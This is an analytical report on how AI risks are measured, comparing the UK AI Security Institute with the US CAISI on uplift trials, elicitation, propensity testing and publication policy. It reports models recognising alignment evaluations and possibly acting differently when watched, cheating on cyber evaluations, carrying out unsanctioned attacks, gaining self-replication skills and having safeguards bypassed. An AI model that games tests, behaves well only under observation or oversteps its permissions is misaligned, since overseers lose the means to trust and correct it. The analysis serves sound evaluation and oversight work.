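An attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that builds a working exploit in 5 percent of attempts would be a poor product, but someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. This approach is practical only if the attempts are cheap and the target's defenders overlook the failures. A risk assessor should therefore report the best result that an attacker with a stated budget could expect, as well as the average. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, the assessor needs to know how often the worst acts occur and how severe they are.

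Official guidance reflects this difference. The Princeton researchers quote AI 800-2 as saying that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", and the International Network recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. But the methods are still immature. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, includes among the field's open questions how to distinguish best- or worst-case performance from average reliability.

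Buyers also care about rare failures. Princeton University researchers point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may be good enough when a person checks its work, but not when it works alone. A plain accuracy score counts all of the agent's failures equally, though some will be harmless, such as an answer in the wrong format, and others could delete a company's database.

The researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures of reliability based on safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They ran each task five times and also varied the wording of instructions, the format of data and the behaviour of the surrounding software. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Those models are now old, so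 the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

This is probably the best evidence that commercial testing can prepare a laboratory for testing dangers. Companies that want to leave agents unsupervised have their own reasons to pay for repeated trials and ratings of how serious each failure was, both of which a risk assessor needs. But five runs per task are far too few to find an act that happens once in 10,000 runs, and buyers care mostly about failures that hurt them.

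### Uplift for employees and for attackers

Uplift studies have an obvious commercial use, because an employer wants to know how much faster its staff work with AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues note in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that researchers typically run them as randomised controlled trials, assigning participants at random to work with or without the model.

NIST uses the word "uplift" for both helpful and harmful tasks. Its *Announcement* (2026) of the agreement with OpenMined mentions "workforce or productivity uplift" as something to measure. Keller and colleagues instead ask whether AI can help people carry out realistic biological laboratory work. The title of the November draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, could cover either use.

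Studies of products and studies of dangers share much of their design. In both, researchers should assign participants at random, decide in advance what counts as success, and have graders judge the work without knowing who used the model. The control group should normally have at least a search engine, because few people work without any tools.

The number of participants needed can differ greatly, though. Suppose programmers take 10 hours on average to finish a task, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, and a model saves them 2 hours. Researchers need about 35 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose instead that 5 percent of novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure using the internet, and the model raises this to 10 percent. The researchers would then need about 430 people in each group, because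 so few people succeed in either.

A trial with 75 novices in each group would be a large undertaking if it involved weeks of laboratory work, yet it would detect that doubling only about one time in five. If it found no significant difference, officials could easily take this as reassurance, even though the trial was too small to detect one reliably. Researchers can learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one gets, but then they have to show that progress on the early steps predicts success at the end.

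Laboratory tasks also have to be safe, so researchers use harmless substitutes, which raise the same doubts as ARIA's stand-in scenarios. These substitutes can be much closer to the dangerous task than ARIA's scenarios are, since growing a harmless virus takes many of the same skills as growing a dangerous one. But they still leave out some steps, such as obtaining the pathogen.

Paskov and colleagues say that the trial methods are well established, but that researchers have not sufficiently studied how those methods interact with the distinctive properties of frontier AI. If a trial takes six months to run and analyse, developers may have released a better model before officials see the result. A benchmark is much quicker to repeat on every new model. A sensible compromise would be to run occasional trials to find out which benchmark scores correlate with real uplift, and to use the benchmarks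 in between. This would work as long as new models don't help people in ways that the benchmarks miss.

### Getting the most out of a model

Product tests usually involve some elicitation, since a buyer can't judge a model fairly if the prompt is confusing. AI 800-2 calls this "performance optimisation". But a buyer can stop optimising once the model performs as well as it would in the buyer's own use, while a risk assessor has to match what a skilled attacker might achieve.

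The main precaution is to avoid tuning the model on the tasks that produce the final score. The International Network recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the total, for improving prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which testers leave alone until they have finished tuning.

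Splitting the tasks this way makes the final score less precise. With 100 hacking tasks, a tester might use 3 for exploration and 75 for tuning, leaving 22 for the final score. If the model solves 11 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval is 50 percent plus or minus 21 points. With all 100 tasks and the same success rate, it would be plus or minus 10. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks could tune on a much smaller share of them, but few testers have that many because serious hacking tasks are expensive.

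The 21 points also leave out the possibility that better tools or another week of work would have raised the score to 80 percent, which may be the largest source of error. They cover the luck of which tasks ended up in the final set. Adding tasks does not reduce the error from limited effort, but testers can estimate it by recording how the score rose as they put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they stopped, it is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

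The network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some have compressed it to save money. A buyer should test the version it will use, but a risk assessor who tested a compressed version of an open-weight model could underestimate what someone with better computers could do with the full version.

### What a model tends to do

Propensity tests need more than a new set of questions, because the measured rate depends on which situations the tester chooses. Suppose a model never cheats on ordinary coding tasks but cheats on 40 percent of nearly impossible ones when it can access the answer file. If 1 in 200 tasks in actual use is like that, the model will cheat on about 1 task in 500. A tester who does not know how often such tasks occur can report only the 40 percent.

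Commercial tests can supply some of the tools for measuring dangers. Princeton University researchers had a language model check complete records of agents' actions against preset rules, such as making no unauthorised changes. It quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. On a customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model tested. A government laboratory could use the same method to look for agents' attempts to leave the test environment.

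Testers would have to check the auditor carefully first. The network advises comparing automated scanners with human judgments on a representative sample of records. For very rare acts, such a sample may contain no examples, so testers would need to add staged ones. An auditor that catches staged violations may still miss real ones.

### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In December 2026 UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which included results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

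If that figure applied to the earlier example, a model that did nothing dangerous in 100 trials would have suspected a test in 96 of them. If it behaved well whenever it was suspicious, only the other four trials would be informative, and four clean trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 53 percent. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 1,200 would be informative, enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 400. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 750,000 trials.

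Even this may be optimistic, because the International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without saying so. The model may therefore have recognised some of the tests in which it showed no sign of doing so. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure unspoken awareness. Researchers might find signs of it in a model's internal activity, but Keller and colleagues list the use of such information in measurement as another open question.

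However, the 96 percent figure does not show that suspicion improved the model's behavior or that the model can tell tests from real use. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere, including when it is working for ordinary customers, may behave well everywhere for that reason. It would be much more worrying if the model suspected a test 96 percent of the time in evaluations and 2 percent of the time in real use, because it could then behave differently in the two settings.

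Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and comparing its behavior. They also need to know how often the model voices suspicion in actual use. Developers hold the records of that use, so a government laboratory with access only to the model cannot work out the figure. Laboratories get little practice at this from ordinary benchmarks, because a model that suspects it is taking a mathematics test still has to solve the problems correctly.

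## What the UK AI Security Institute funds and finds

Britain has already tried what advocates of direct funding want the United States to do. Since November 2023 it has paid UK AISI to study the risks of frontier models, without first building a laboratory for commercial benchmarks. If the institute has measured dangers well, governments don't need to wait for AI's customers to pay for developing the methods. Its difficulties are also informative, because they can't be attributed to American politics.

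### Eleven teams and their questions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its current research plan, *Our Research Agenda*, in May 2025. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced AI makes worse. The table covers eight of its eleven teams.

| Team | Main question | How it works |
|---|---|---|
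| Cyber misuse | How much could AI help people attack computer systems, including critical infrastructure? | More than 80 automated tests, and experts who try to get as much useful help from a model as they can |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How much could a scientifically skilled model help someone do harm? | Mostly unpublished |
| Criminal misuse | What can criminals do with a model that they could not do with the internet alone? | Requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement |
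| Autonomous systems | Could a model escape human control, and would it try? | Tasks on simulated websites and networks |
| Human influence | Can AI deceive or manipulate people? | Experiments with volunteers, and surveys |
| Societal resilience | What could go wrong as whole sectors come to rely on AI? | Data on how people use AI, interviews and case studies |
| Safeguards | Can attackers get past a model's refusals and filters? | Automated attacks and human specialists |
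| Alignment | How can developers build models that do not try to cause harm? | Mathematical theory and experiments, starting with honesty |

Another team studies how to limit the harm an untrusted model could do while in use. The remaining two work on measurement. One checks the statistics and claims behind UK AISI's own tests, and the other works on elicitation. In May 2025 the elicitation team's agent had the best score on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a commercial benchmark that tests ordinary programming.

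To find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet, the autonomy team divided the problem into smaller skills and built 50 tasks to test them. Suppose copying takes five independent steps and a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each. It will complete all five about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent for each step the figure is 33 percent, and at 95 percent it is 77 percent. Testing each step would give some warning of a rise that would look like a sudden jump from almost nothing if only complete attempts were tested.

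Other tests share weaknesses with the American ones. The criminal misuse team has a language model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. Like CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2, this measures compliance but not whether the answers would be useful. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged this limitation and planned to compare people using a model with people using internet search.

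UK AISI has published much more work on propensity than CAISI has. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and a July 2026 finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

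### Grants to outside researchers

UK AISI also funds research outside government. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on systemic safety, which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that depend on AI. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the limit of £200,000 each. Researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply for work on subjects including misuse, human oversight, alignment and the protection of critical systems such as energy grids. According to the press release *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, proposals that would not go ahead without the grant would get priority. That rule is sensible if the government funds such work because the market neglects it.

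The Alignment Project is much larger. In February 2026 UK AISI announced its first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to these 60, though some may be for later rounds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the aim as developing "mitigations", either by preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions or by designing systems that do not attempt them. Researchers need tests to learn whether a mitigation works, but much of the £27 million should not count as British spending on measurement.

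Some of the project's funding comes from companies whose models UK AISI tests. Anthropic backed the project when it began in 2025, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

### Two years of tests in the Frontier AI Trends Report

For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI combined two years of its own tests to follow changes over time. Among its findings were these:

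- Models completed about 50 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about 10 percent in early 2024.
- People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure if they used a model than if they had only the internet.
- Testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined. But for two models released six months apart, the time they needed to find a general method rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.
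- Success on tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025.

The biology result measures uplift, so it is closer to measuring danger than anything in CAISI's three 2026 reports on Chinese models. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. A fivefold increase also matters much more if it is from 15 to 75 percent than from 1 to 5 percent.

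The safeguards result indicates that developers can make attacks take longer, but seven hours is still only about a day's work for a specialist, and other people can reuse the method once someone has found it. The self-replication tests used simplified environments, so the 60 percent success rate is not a model's chance of succeeding on the real internet. UK AISI's figures are most useful for comparing successive models, provided that it elicited their abilities equally well. If the testers became more skilled over the two years, some of the models' apparent progress came from better testing.

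### How far open models are behind

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated how long open models, which anyone can download, take to match the hacking skills of closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers. It paired recent open models with closed ones that performed about as well on its cyber tests, then compared release dates. The institute reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

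CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. That is compatible with UK AISI's estimate, because UK AISI tested only hacking, which made up just a fifth of CAISI's score. UK AISI's estimate is more relevant to a bank worried about break-ins. The bank may have only four to seven months after a closed model acquires a new hacking skill to fix its systems before criminals can run a similar model without restrictions.

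The shorter lag gives defenders less time, but open models may be no closer to the leading closed models in ability. UK AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It estimates that this length was doubling every eight months at first and in under five months by February 2026. With a doubling time of eight months, a lag of six to ten months means that the leading closed models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. With a doubling time of five months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.7 to 2.6 times as long.

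### Persuading 76,977 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the Human Influence team's best-known study, appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants. People discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved compared with a control group's. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

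Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual had less effect. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with information, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

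A commercial laboratory could run such a study, but a company that sells persuasive chatbots might not want to publish the result about accuracy. Public money also bought unusual precision. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 2.6 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 0.6 with 20,000. Researchers need the smaller margin to compare techniques whose effects differ by only a point or two. Recruiting thousands of people for a short online chat is far easier than recruiting hundreds for weeks of laboratory work, so this success is little evidence that UK AISI could run biology trials of the same size.

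The participants had agreed to take part and were paying attention. A propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the chatbot, so the effects outside the experiment could be much smaller. But the training result suggests that testing only the version a developer releases would understate what someone could do with an open model. Advertisers and propagandists can also read the study and learn which techniques work.

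### The letter of 29 November 2026

In November, UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the prime minister their overall assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their main conclusion, reported in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

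The firmest numbers in the letter are the doubling times for cyber tasks, which Woollacott (2026) summarised in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, it will grow from one hour to 2.8 hours in a year. If it doubles every five months, it will grow to 5.3 hours. The directors added that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

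These measurements come from what UK AISI calls a "narrow cyber suite". They support a warning about hacking much better than one about AI systems building their successors without human involvement (recursive self-improvement), which the suite does not measure. The directors wrote, reasonably, that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", citing companies' growing use of AI to build their next models.

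Burnham was less cautious, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

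By this measure UK AISI has far more influence than CAISI had when the American government restricted Anthropic's models. But so far its influence has been on speeches, budgets and diplomacy. The letter did not stop any company from training or releasing a model.

### Access that companies can withdraw

UK AISI has no legal power to require developers to hand over models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but warn that its way of working depends on companies' goodwill and has been under threat. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham about it in Parliament (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).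 The report suggests that money and expertise do not guarantee access. The break was not permanent, since by December UK AISI had published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

UK AISI partners with the companies whose models it tests. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. Several of its leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its *About* page presents the "privileged access" from close collaboration as one of its strengths. This access probably is a strength, since an outsider would struggle to test a model before release, but a developer could punish unwelcome findings by withdrawing it.

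The best available test of UK AISI's independence is whether it publishes such findings. The company that makes GPT-6 Astra helps to fund the Alignment Project, yet UK AISI reported that the model behaved worse than its predecessors. In October it also published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. Outsiders cannot see what UK AISI chose not to publish, but an institute captured by the companies it tests would be very unlikely to have published these reports.

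Voluntary access looked more fragile as the dangers of testing became clearer. In July 2026, UK AISI had a serious incident in which agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. It may lose public trust if it criticises companies too little, but companies may become less willing to help it if it supports compulsory rules too strongly.

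The institute's own accountability is imperfect. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for confirmation.

### Adoption, bias and the new name

British ministers justify UK AISI partly as the US government justifies commercial measurement. They announced the Challenge Fund as a way to "ramp up public trust and adoption". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the public would have confidence in AI's potential only if the government reduced the risks, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). UK AISI's own research agenda opens with economic growth and public services.

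In February 2026, UK AISI published a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. This commercial study is a small part of its published work. The British government treats AI adoption mostly as a reason to test for risks, whereas in the American Action Plan adoption also determines much of what the government wants to test.

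The government narrowed the institute's remit when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had included biased advice and skewed views among the harms of AI. When the government announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. ADS reported in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) that protecting national security and preventing crime would be founding principles of Britain's approach. The research organisation AI Now objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argued that frontier models carry security risks of their own when governments use them for defence.

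The change was smaller in practice than the announcement suggested. Seven months later, UK AISI published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, a subject close to free speech. The change is clearer for bias, which has no team of its own. Loss of control stayed in the remit. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. CAISI's mandate is narrower on this point.

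### Money, mandate, staff and publication

UK AISI's much larger budget explains a good deal of the contrast with CAISI, the American centre, including most of the difference in staff. CAISI, with about $10 million a year, could not have paid for eleven research teams, grants to dozens of outside projects and experiments on tens of thousands of people.

British officials have also been better at recruiting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI attracted leading technical staff even though it paid less than industry, the problem that the president's science adviser described to Congress. It seems to have helped that UK AISI was set up like a start-up inside the government and had well-known researchers among its leaders. The two institutes differ less in leadership turnover than one might think. UK AISI had an interim director in June 2026 and new directors by the autumn. In September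 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

CAISI published no tests of whether American models misbehave without being instructed to. Its mandate is a more likely explanation than its budget, since such tests can be much cheaper than laboratory trials and CAISI had access to the models. Such mandates are political choices in both countries. UK AISI, for example, is a directorate of a government department, and ministers changed its priorities in 2025 with an announcement.

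Publication policy may explain even more of the visible difference between the two institutes. UK AISI published about 40 posts between February and October 2026. Some were only announcements, but others included separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the test reports it published that year were about Chinese models. If some of the unpublished evaluations covered propensity, the institutes' work is more alike than outsiders can see. In June, American officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, while in November Burnham asked UK AISI to publish its directors' warning.

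UK AISI withholds most of its chemical and biological work, although in October 2026 it published a study of open protein models. The study found that removing dangerous material from the models' training data worked well as a safeguard, but that further training could undo this safeguard. UK AISI does publish a lot about hacking, whereas the American government has made its main hacking tests secret.

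The White House's request for 2027 could help to separate these explanations, because it would more than double the American centre's budget without changing its mandate or lifting the restrictions on publication. If the centre then published tests of how American models behave when nobody has told them to do harm, lack of money would look like the main reason it had not done so before. If it hired 34 more people and still published no such tests, the mandate or the publication policy would be a better explanation.
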